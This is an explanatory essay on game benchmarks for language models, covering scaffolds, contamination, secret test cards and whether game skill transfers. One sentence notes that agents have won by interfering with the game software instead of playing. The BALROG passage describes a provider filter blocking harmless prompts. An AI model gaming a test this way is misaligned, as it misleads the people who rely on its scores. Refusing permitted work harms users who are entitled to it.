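More reasoning usually helps when the game waits for the model. In *LLM CHESS*, going from low to high reasoning effort added up to 20 points against the random player, but it also made OpenAI's models more likely to time out. The study excludes games with timeouts from its results against the random player but includes them in its results against a chess engine, so timeouts lower a slow model's score only against the engine.

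The number of attempts can matter even more. Fujinuma and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro a slow run through a level of *SuperTux*, an open-source platform game, and 200 rounds to improve it. The model cut the run from 9,498 frames to 9,428 when it had one trial per round, and to 1,847, within 7% of the human record, when it had up to 200. A list that gave only the model's name and time would not show the reason for this difference.

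Memory between turns can also affect a score. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, GPT-6 Astra scored much higher in a harness that preserved its reasoning.

### LMGame-Bench

*lmgame-Bench* (2025) tested the effect of scaffolds directly by running 13 models on six well-known games. These are *Super Mario Bros.*, *Tetris*, Sokoban, *Candy Crush*, the number-merging puzzle *2048* and *Ace Attorney*, a courtroom drama in which the player looks for contradictions in testimony. The designers can switch three kinds of help on or off:

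- The perception module turns the screen into text. In the four grid games, it reads exact positions from the game software, such as "Box at (2,3)". In the other two, OpenAI's model o3 describes the picture.
- The memory module supplies recent states and actions, along with short lessons about which actions to avoid. Again, o3 writes these lessons, whichever model is playing.
- The reasoning module lets a model reason at length before it answers.

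An automatic procedure also improves the wording of the prompts. In *2048*, the procedure reduced the variation between differently worded prompts by 34% to 64%.

Without perception and memory support, 60% of runs by models that accept images beat random play, compared with 86.7% with support. These are some of the scores, mostly averages of three runs:

| Player | Sokoban, without and with support | *2048*, without and with | *Candy Crush*, without and with |
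|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0 → 8.0 | 128.2 → 128.0 | 106 → 647 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 → 4.3 | 120.5 → 117.3 | 177 → 416 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 → 2.3 | 114.2 → 113.3 | 126 → 484 |
| GPT-4o | 0 → 0 | 70.4 → 106.7 | 59 → 147 |
| Random play | 0 | 100.4 | 117 |

A model can gain many points and still play badly. In *2048*, GPT-4o improved by 36 points but only reached about the level of random play. The support also widened o3's lead over GPT-4o in *Candy Crush* from 47 points to 500, but narrowed it in *2048* from 58 to 21.

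Testing the two modules separately shows where the gains came from. In Sokoban, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 1.0 to 6.0 with perception support alone and didn't improve with memory alone. In *2048*, GPT-4o rose from 70.4 to 107.0 with memory alone but only to 73.3 with perception alone. In *Super Mario Bros.*, scores varied so much between runs that the support had no clear effect.

### Do scaffolds reveal ability or supply it?

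One view is that a scaffold reveals an ability that another weakness was hiding, and the Sokoban results fit this view. A list of coordinates doesn't tell a player which box to push, and GPT-4o still scored zero with it. Gemini must already have been able to plan some of the solutions, but it couldn't read the picture well enough to do so.

The opposing view is that a scaffold supplies the ability. The lessons in the memory module are advice about how to play, so when GPT-4o improves with them, some of the improvement is due to o3. A route-planning tool, like the one in Gemini's public Pokémon run, also makes decisions the player would otherwise make.

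Both views can be right, depending on the help and on what the score is meant to measure. Coordinates only restate what is on the screen, so they are fair in a test of planning but would ruin a test of perception. Advice and routes contain part of the decision. To see how much of GPT-4o's gain came from o3, a tester could have GPT-4o write its own lessons and compare the result with the one from o3's lessons. To test a harness that blocks dangerous moves, the tester could attach it to a random player, since any improvement would have to come from the harness.

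If scaffolds mostly made up for weaknesses, the best models should gain least from them. *Beyond the Model* (2026) found roughly this pattern for coding agents built on Qwen models, but a less regular one for DeepSeek models. The paper suggests that the weakest models can't use a complex scaffold reliably, while the strongest can solve many tasks without one. In LMGame-Bench, the results for *2048* fit the idea that weak models gain most, but those for Sokoban and *Candy Crush* don't. A single correction for "scaffold advantage" therefore wouldn't work, so testers have to publish results both with and without a scaffold.

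### StarSkirmish: writing the player

Letting a model write and run code can change which ability a game tests. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gives each model one hour to write a C++ program, or bot, that plays the real-time strategy game *StarCraft: Brood War*. The model starts with a bot that only gathers resources. It also gets the source code of three demonstration bots, a combat simulator and a map analyser. It can compile its bot, play practice games and read the logs.

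When the hour ends, the bot plays 18 games against each of 13 fixed opponents, ten of which are competitive bots written by people. A model's score is the average win rate of five bots, each from a separate run.

The model makes no moves in the scored games. It doesn't have to read a screen or react in time, so a model far too slow to play StarCraft directly could still do well. It can respond to an opponent's habits only if it has written code for that in advance. The benchmark mainly tests programming and the ability to learn from practice games.

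GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but its bots won only 7% of their games against the three strongest opponents. The number of practice games a model played against the seven strongest bots best predicted its score. Astra began these games early in the hour, while its own bot was still losing them. Claude Fable 5.1 was an exception, scoring 37 after practising almost entirely against weaker bots. With only nine models, we can't conclude that harder practice causes better results, but a tester could check by assigning the practice opponents.

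An hour of real time also favours models that run on fast computers. Results varied between runs too, and Gemini 4 Argon's best and worst bots were 18 points apart. The previous version of the benchmark used one harness for all models and a lower reasoning setting, while this one uses each company's own harness and, for nearly every model, the maximum setting. If a model has moved up or down, you can't tell from the scores which change was responsible.

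In *OptiArena* (2026), models also write game-playing programs, but they can't see some of the openings or the reference opponents' code. This makes it harder to write a program that beats only those opponents.

### What a model may remember

A model can also score well because its training data covered the game. How much this helps depends on what the model remembers. A memorised chess opening is useful until the opponent departs from it. A walkthrough of a text adventure can contain every command needed to finish the game. A published strategy, such as the equilibrium for Kuhn poker, works for every new deal.

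*Cards Against Contamination* (Alrashed, Wang and Orabona, 2026) reports finding *Zork* and other text adventures in C4, a large collection of web text used for training, and TextWorld's code in a similar collection of software. This doesn't prove that a model can recall the material when it plays. No model in TextQuests finished an adventure without hints, although people have published solutions for decades. Memory can also mislead a model. Fujinuma and colleagues cite a report that Gemini 2.5 Pro confused two versions of Pokémon and expected to need tea where the game required soda.

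In one of LMGame-Bench's two main checks for memorised material, six models had to put ten shuffled frames from the start of *Super Mario Bros.* in order. The highest accuracy was 31%, compared with 9% for guessing. Models that ordered the frames better also tended to play better, but the correlation (0.71) wasn't statistically significant, and the paper concludes that visual memory isn't a major factor. Six models are too few to support that conclusion, and a model could have memorised where the pits are without being able to sort screenshots.

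In the second, more informative check, models tried to write the evidence lists and courtroom scripts of two *Ace Attorney* cases, and software measured how closely they matched the originals. Across 11 models, this similarity had a correlation of 0.77 with the game score. The researchers then replaced names with labels such as "Lawyer 1", paraphrased the text, told the models to forget the game and required them to explain their reasoning. The correlation fell to 0.62 and was no longer statistically significant, and the paper says it disappeared.

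That description is too strong. The later figure appears to cover only six models, and with so few, even a correlation of 0.8 wouldn't be significant. Before the changes, the correlation in a subset of six models was 0.87, so the changes probably weakened the link without removing it. Changing the names leaves the plot intact, so a model may still recognise it. The original correlation doesn't prove that memory caused the high scores, because more capable models may both remember more text and reason better.

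### Random layouts, obscure games and altered rules

Random generation prevents a model from replaying a memorised solution, but the model can still use general strategies, such as keeping Sokoban boxes out of corners. Game Arena has a chess mode that reduces models' reliance on a narrow set of lines by starting each game from one of 20 two-move openings. These are the 20 most popular openings on the chess site Lichess, and therefore among the best documented, so the mode doesn't take models far beyond what they may have memorised.

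A model can have read less strategy for obscure games than for popular ones. *GameBench* (2024) chose its games for this reason, and GPT-4 without a scaffold did worse than random play. This advantage of obscure games weakens as people publish transcripts and advice. It is also hard to tell whether a model does worse at an obscure game because it remembers less or because the game is harder.

Fujinuma and colleagues tried to separate the two by pairing *Pokémon* with *Tuxemon*, a little-known open-source game of the same type. Ten models tried to improve a slow run in each game, and their rankings in the two games were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.18. The researchers consider this consistent with memorisation of *Pokémon*. But no model improved the *Pokémon* run by more than 1%, and results that close together could produce a low correlation even if memorisation played no part.

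Changing a rule makes some memorised strategies harmful. In one version of tic-tac-toe, the first player to get three in a row loses. Perfect play leads to a draw in both this version and the standard one, but a model that uses the standard strategy will complete a line and lose. A lower score in the altered version could reflect memorisation, or it could mean that the model reasons poorly about any unfamiliar rule. Testing several changes, including some that leave the usual strategy intact, would help distinguish these explanations.

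### TCG-Bench: a public game with secret cards

Alrashed and colleagues instead keep part of their game secret. Their benchmark, TCG-Bench, uses a new two-player card game in which each player tries to reduce the other's 10 life points to zero. The game software and a set of practice cards are public, but the 30 cards used for scoring are private, and the researchers can replace them if they leak.

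The opponent's strength is adjustable. For each legal move, the opponent simulates $k$ games with random play, then chooses the move that wins most often. The tested models' average win rate fell from 35.8% at $k = 1$ to 2.5% at $k = 1{,}000$, so the benchmark can still measure large improvements.

In a test of how much exposure could help, training a small model, SmolLM3-3B, on 2,000 examples of expert play mixed with 8,000 ordinary training examples raised its win rate at $k = 5$ from 16% to 30%. Some of that gain may have come from learning to format answers, since the harness replaces badly formatted moves with random ones. A more lenient reading of Qwen3-235B's answers made a similar difference, raising its win rate at $k = 2$ from about 20% to 33%. Training a second SmolLM3-3B on the same answer format but with random moves would have shown how much of the gain came from strategy.

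Secrecy has limits here too, because the prompt includes the card descriptions and a company that runs a model on its own servers receives them during the test. Replacing the cards would solve that problem but could change the difficulty. Against equally strong opponents and with lenient reading, Qwen3-235B won about 33% of games with the private cards and 19% with the public ones. Alrashed and colleagues expect a new set to preserve comparisons over time, but some of the old models would have to play with the new cards too.

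None of these remedies prevents deliberate training on similar games. A developer could use TCG-Bench's public software to train a model on millions of games with invented cards, without seeing the private cards. Whether this would make the score misleading depends on how far the training carries over to other games. In LMGame-Bench's experiments, training on simplified Sokoban improved a small model's results at *Tetris*. A model that has learned to play card games well in general has a real ability, but its score no longer shows how it would handle an unfamiliar type of game. To test that, the designers would have to change the game's structure as well as its cards.

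### Failures that have little to do with skill

Sometimes a model scores low because it couldn't play properly. In BALROG, the Gemini models scored zero on TextWorld because Google's filter blocked harmless prompts. That zero fairly reflects what a customer would have got from the service that day, but it should count as missing data on the models' exploration or planning.

The language of the prompt can also affect a score. In TCG-Bench, Qwen3-32B used the required answer format 89.2% of the time in English and 76.8% in Arabic, so part of its weaker performance in Arabic came from formatting rather than card play.

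High scores need checking too, because agents have sometimes won by interfering with the game software instead of playing.

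## Whether game scores predict other abilities

A company that wants a model to negotiate with its suppliers might look up the Bargaining ratings in Game Arena. The ratings will help only if they reflect an ability that also matters outside the game. Anyone who uses Sokoban to test planning, or Werewolf to test deception, relies on the same assumption.

Researchers can check whether models that do well in one game also do well in others, whether game scores correlate with scores on other tests, and whether training a model on games improves its performance on other tasks. A correlation can make game scores useful for predicting other abilities without showing that training on games would improve those abilities. Among schoolchildren, for example, height predicts vocabulary because older children are taller and know more words, but growing taller doesn't improve a child's vocabulary. Training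 can also transfer better in one direction than the other, which a correlation can't show. *Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models* (2025) found that training on one simple text game helped with a second game more than training on the second helped with the first.

### Agreement between games

If planning were a distinct ability that largely decided results, models should rank similarly in all games that need a lot of it. The 15 raters in Plomecka and colleagues' study scored the Game Arena games from 0 to 5 on six demands: planning, tactics, spatial reasoning, reasoning about uncertainty and beliefs, social reasoning, and language. The table compares some of their average scores with how closely each game's ranking matches the chess ranking, for the 37 models rated in all six games:

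| Game | Planning | Spatial | Language | Rank correlation with chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4.93 | 3.87 | 0.13 | – |
| Four in a Row | 4.50 | 3.36 | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| Word Association | 1.22 | 0.44 | 4.56 | 0.79 |
| Checkers | 4.40 | 3.47 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| Lines of Action | 4.67 | 4.67 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| Dots and Boxes | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 0.47 |

The models' chess ranking matches their ranking in Word Association, a word game, better than their rankings in three of the four other board games. The raters scored Dots and Boxes within one point of chess on all six demands, yet it has the lowest correlation with chess. Part of the reason is Gemini 4 Carbon, which ranks first at chess and last at Dots and Boxes, possibly because of forfeits. Without it, the correlation rises to 0.59, still well below the 0.77 for Word Association. The raters may be right about what a person needs to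 play these games well, but the models' results don't group the games the same way.

### The skill profiles

Plomecka and colleagues use the ratings to give each model a score for each demand. In simplified form, the score of model $i$ for demand $d$ is

$$s_{i,d} = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_g m_{i,g}\,e_{g,d}$$

where $m_{i,g}$ is the model's average margin over the other models in game $g$, $e_{g,d}$ is the raters' score for that game and demand, and $n_i$ is the number of games the model played. They then rescale each demand so that the weakest model gets 0 and the strongest gets 1.

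The main example is Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had almost equal overall ratings in the first release, 247.0 and 243.3, though by November they were 248.2 and 221.8. Opus 5 scores higher on planning, tactics and spatial reasoning, and Sol scores higher on beliefs, social reasoning and language. Their direct matches mostly fit this pattern. Opus 5 won 54 of 68 games of checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes and Lines of Action, with one draw, while Sol did better in poker and Bargaining.

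The two models clearly have different strengths, but the labels given to those strengths are doubtful. Sol won all eight of their chess games, even though the raters thought chess needed more planning than any other game. Differences in effort might also explain the results. Opus 5 wrote between 1.7 and 2.9 times as many reasoning tokens per turn as Sol in the four board games it won, and Sol wrote about twice as many as Opus 5 in poker and Bargaining. But effort can't explain every result, because Opus 5 wrote three times as much as Sol in Coin Game and the match was a draw.

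The formula would produce a profile even if the labels meant nothing. If the raters had scored each game by its age, every model would get a score for playing old games, and some would look especially good at it. Agreement among raters shows that they share an opinion about the games, but not that models use six separate abilities. Some games also had few raters, with only three each for Lines of Action and Coin Game.

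The scores can also depend on unexpected games. Opus 5 has no current results in Word Association, so its language score comes almost entirely from Bargaining and poker. The margins come from a separate calculation that compresses the models' ratings in each game into a range 0.6 to 9.9 points wide, depending on the game. If chess has the widest range and Bargaining the narrowest, as on the public leaderboards, chess affects the social score more than Bargaining does ($0.67 \times 9.9 \approx 6.6$, compared with $4.14 \times 0.6 \approx 2.5$).

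A tester could check the labels by leaving out one game at a time and predicting its results, first from the models' overall ratings and then from their profiles. If the profiles predicted no better than the overall ratings, the labels would add nothing.

### Skills inferred from the results

Another approach infers the skills from match results, without asking experts. *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* (2025) does this with about 38,000 TextArena matches between 57 models, and some human players, in 30 two-player games. It places each model and game in a shared space with a few dimensions, where games with similar patterns of results are close together.

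It also separates matches that end early, because of a timeout or repeated invalid moves, from those that end in a win, draw or loss. The chance of winning a valid game is then

$$P(\text{win}) = P(\text{valid ending}) \times P(\text{win} \mid \text{valid ending})$$

A plain win rate combines how well a model plays with how reliably it makes legal moves, so penalties for illegal moves can change a ranking. Separating the two also matters for predicting other abilities, because a reliable model may score well on a mathematics test partly by giving its answers in the required format.

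The framework can use the inferred skills to predict performance on other tasks, such as solving mathematics problems. Strong models tend to be good at both games and mathematics, so a successful prediction would be evidence of a specific link only if it were more accurate than one based on overall win rate. The framework doesn't name the skills it infers, so a researcher who calls one "planning" is making the same kind of judgement as the Game Arena raters.

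### LMGame-Bench's correlations

*lmgame-Bench* compared game scores with 20 other tests. Sokoban scores correlated strongly with mathematics and coding, *Candy Crush* with coding, and *Ace Attorney* with a language test. *Tetris* and *2048* scores correlated with pattern-spotting puzzles. The paper concludes that each game draws on a particular mix of familiar abilities.

These correlations come from only eight models. With so few models, the measured correlation between two unrelated scores will be above 0.74 or below −0.74 about 5% of the time. Five games and 20 tests make 100 pairs, so we would expect about five correlations this strong even if no game were related to any test.

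The choice of models may also explain the Sokoban result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick scored zero at Sokoban even with the benchmark's scaffolds. The other five models all scored above zero. They reason at length before answering, and companies train such models heavily on mathematics and code. Comparing reasoning models with older ones would produce the same correlation, whatever Sokoban measures.

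The paper then predicts each game's ranking from scores in language, physics, vision, mathematics and coding. The predictions correlate with the real rankings at 0.93 for Sokoban and 0.86 for *Candy Crush*, but only 0.30 for *Super Mario Bros.* and 0.25 for *2048*. The two high correlations are limited evidence of a real relationship because the fit uses five predictors for only eight models. With that many predictors, an ordinary linear fit to random numbers explains 5/7 of the variation on average, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85. The paper's weights are all zero or positive, so its fit was probably more restricted, but a proper test would predict the rankings of models left out of the fit.

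### Training on games

Training experiments avoid some of these problems because they compare a model with an earlier version of itself. *lmgame-Bench* trained Qwen2.5-7B on simplified versions of Sokoban and *Tetris*, then tested it on other tasks. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Test | Before training | After Sokoban | After *Tetris* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 6 by 6 board | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
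| *Tetris*, one type of block | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks), described in text | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Blocksworld, two-dimensional version | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| WebShop (simulated online shopping) | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| BIRD (database queries) | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

Sokoban training more than tripled the score on two-dimensional Blocksworld but didn't improve the score on the text version. Better planning should have raised both scores, so the model probably learned to read layouts. That wouldn't explain the gain on WebShop, where perhaps the model got used to giving one valid action per turn. Mathematics scores didn't improve and database query scores fell, even though the same paper found that Sokoban scores correlate with mathematics and coding scores.

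Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, did find gains in mathematics after training models by self-play, in which one model plays both sides and so always faces an equal opponent. The games were tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation, all from TextArena. Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests of mathematics and other reasoning rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, although this training included no mathematics problems.

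The controls make this result more convincing because they show that the gain depended on how the model practised. A copy trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model reached only 39.7%. Training against a fixed opponent helped at first and then levelled off, and training against random play failed completely.

But the gain was much smaller in models with more prior training. It was 2.0 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had been trained to follow instructions, and 1.4 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 that already reasoned at length. Self-play may mostly have taught the base models to use abilities they already had, for instance by working through a problem case by case.

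Liu and colleagues also argue that different games teach different skills. In matches between models trained on a single game, the Kuhn poker specialist won 91.7% of its games of Pig, a dice game, and the negotiation specialist won 1.1%. They attribute this to the poker specialist's skill with probabilities. But against Gemini 2.0 Flash, both specialists won almost 99% of their games of Pig. The base model, without game training, won 0.2%, and an ordinary instruction-tuned model won 97.6%, so most of the improvement at Pig probably came from learning basics such as giving usable answers. Training on Kuhn poker alone also raised the reasoning average to 43.4%, nearly as much as training on all three games.

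Another control is to train on something other than games. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 games drawn with text symbols. The trained model scored 63.48% on Reasoning Gym, a large set of automatically generated problems, which was higher than both the original model and versions trained on mathematics or code. This is good evidence that games can be useful training material. However, Reasoning Gym includes many logic puzzles and small games, so it is closer to the training games than a mathematics exam would be.

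Gains from training don't always carry over to other games, let alone other tasks. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li et al., 2026) describes training Qwen3-4B on three games with hidden roles, including Werewolf, first by imitating winning players and then by learning from wins and losses. The second stage raised the model's win rate against Gemma-3-27B from 56.7% to 81.1% in the training games and from 39.7% to 54.4% in three similar games it hadn't seen. A repeat run reproduced the gain in the training games but not in the unseen ones, where the model's win rate was 38.1%.

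A change of opponent shows more precisely what the model had learned. These win rates cover all six games:

| Model's side | Opponent | After imitation | After learning from results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the hidden player | Gemma-3-27B (used in training) | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Finding the hidden player | Qwen3.8-27B (new) | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Staying hidden | Gemma-3-27B (used in training) | 51.9% | 74.4% |
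| Staying hidden | Qwen3.8-27B (new) | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The model's improvement at finding hidden players carried over to the new opponent, but its improvement at staying hidden did not, so it had probably learned to fool Gemma in particular. Testing against Gemma alone would have suggested a large general gain in deception.

### Telling the explanations apart

General quality could explain many of the correlations. Larger and newer models tend to be better at most things, so almost any two tests will agree to some extent. Suppose that Bargaining ratings correlate at 0.6 with success in real negotiations, and that both correlate at 0.75 with a general test. The correlation that remains after allowing for the general test is

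$$\frac{0.6 - 0.75 \times 0.75}{\sqrt{(1-0.75^2)(1-0.75^2)}} \approx 0.09$$

The company choosing a negotiator could then use the general test and ignore Bargaining. It would learn more by comparing many pairs of models with equal general scores but very different Bargaining ratings.

Shared training data could also make scores on different tests correlate, and Game Arena results are some evidence that a company's training matters. All eight Gemini models are in the top 12 at chess, and the bottom four are all Claude models. In Dots and Boxes, six of the top ten are Claude models. Planning ability can't easily explain both results, and it's more likely that each company's training happened to suit some games better than others. Testers can reduce this problem by using newly invented games and by checking whether a correlation holds within each company's models.

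The same pattern makes the samples smaller than they seem, because 39 models from four companies are not 39 independent cases. Even if the models were independent, a measured correlation of 0.7 across eight of them would be compatible with true values from about 0 to 0.94. With 57 models, the range would narrow to 0.54 to 0.81.

Training experiments can separate these explanations better than correlations can. For the negotiation example, researchers could train three copies of an open model by the same amount: one on Bargaining, one on a board game, and one on Bargaining with random rewards. If only the first copy became better at negotiating with people across repeated runs, general quality and familiarity with the format couldn't explain the gain.
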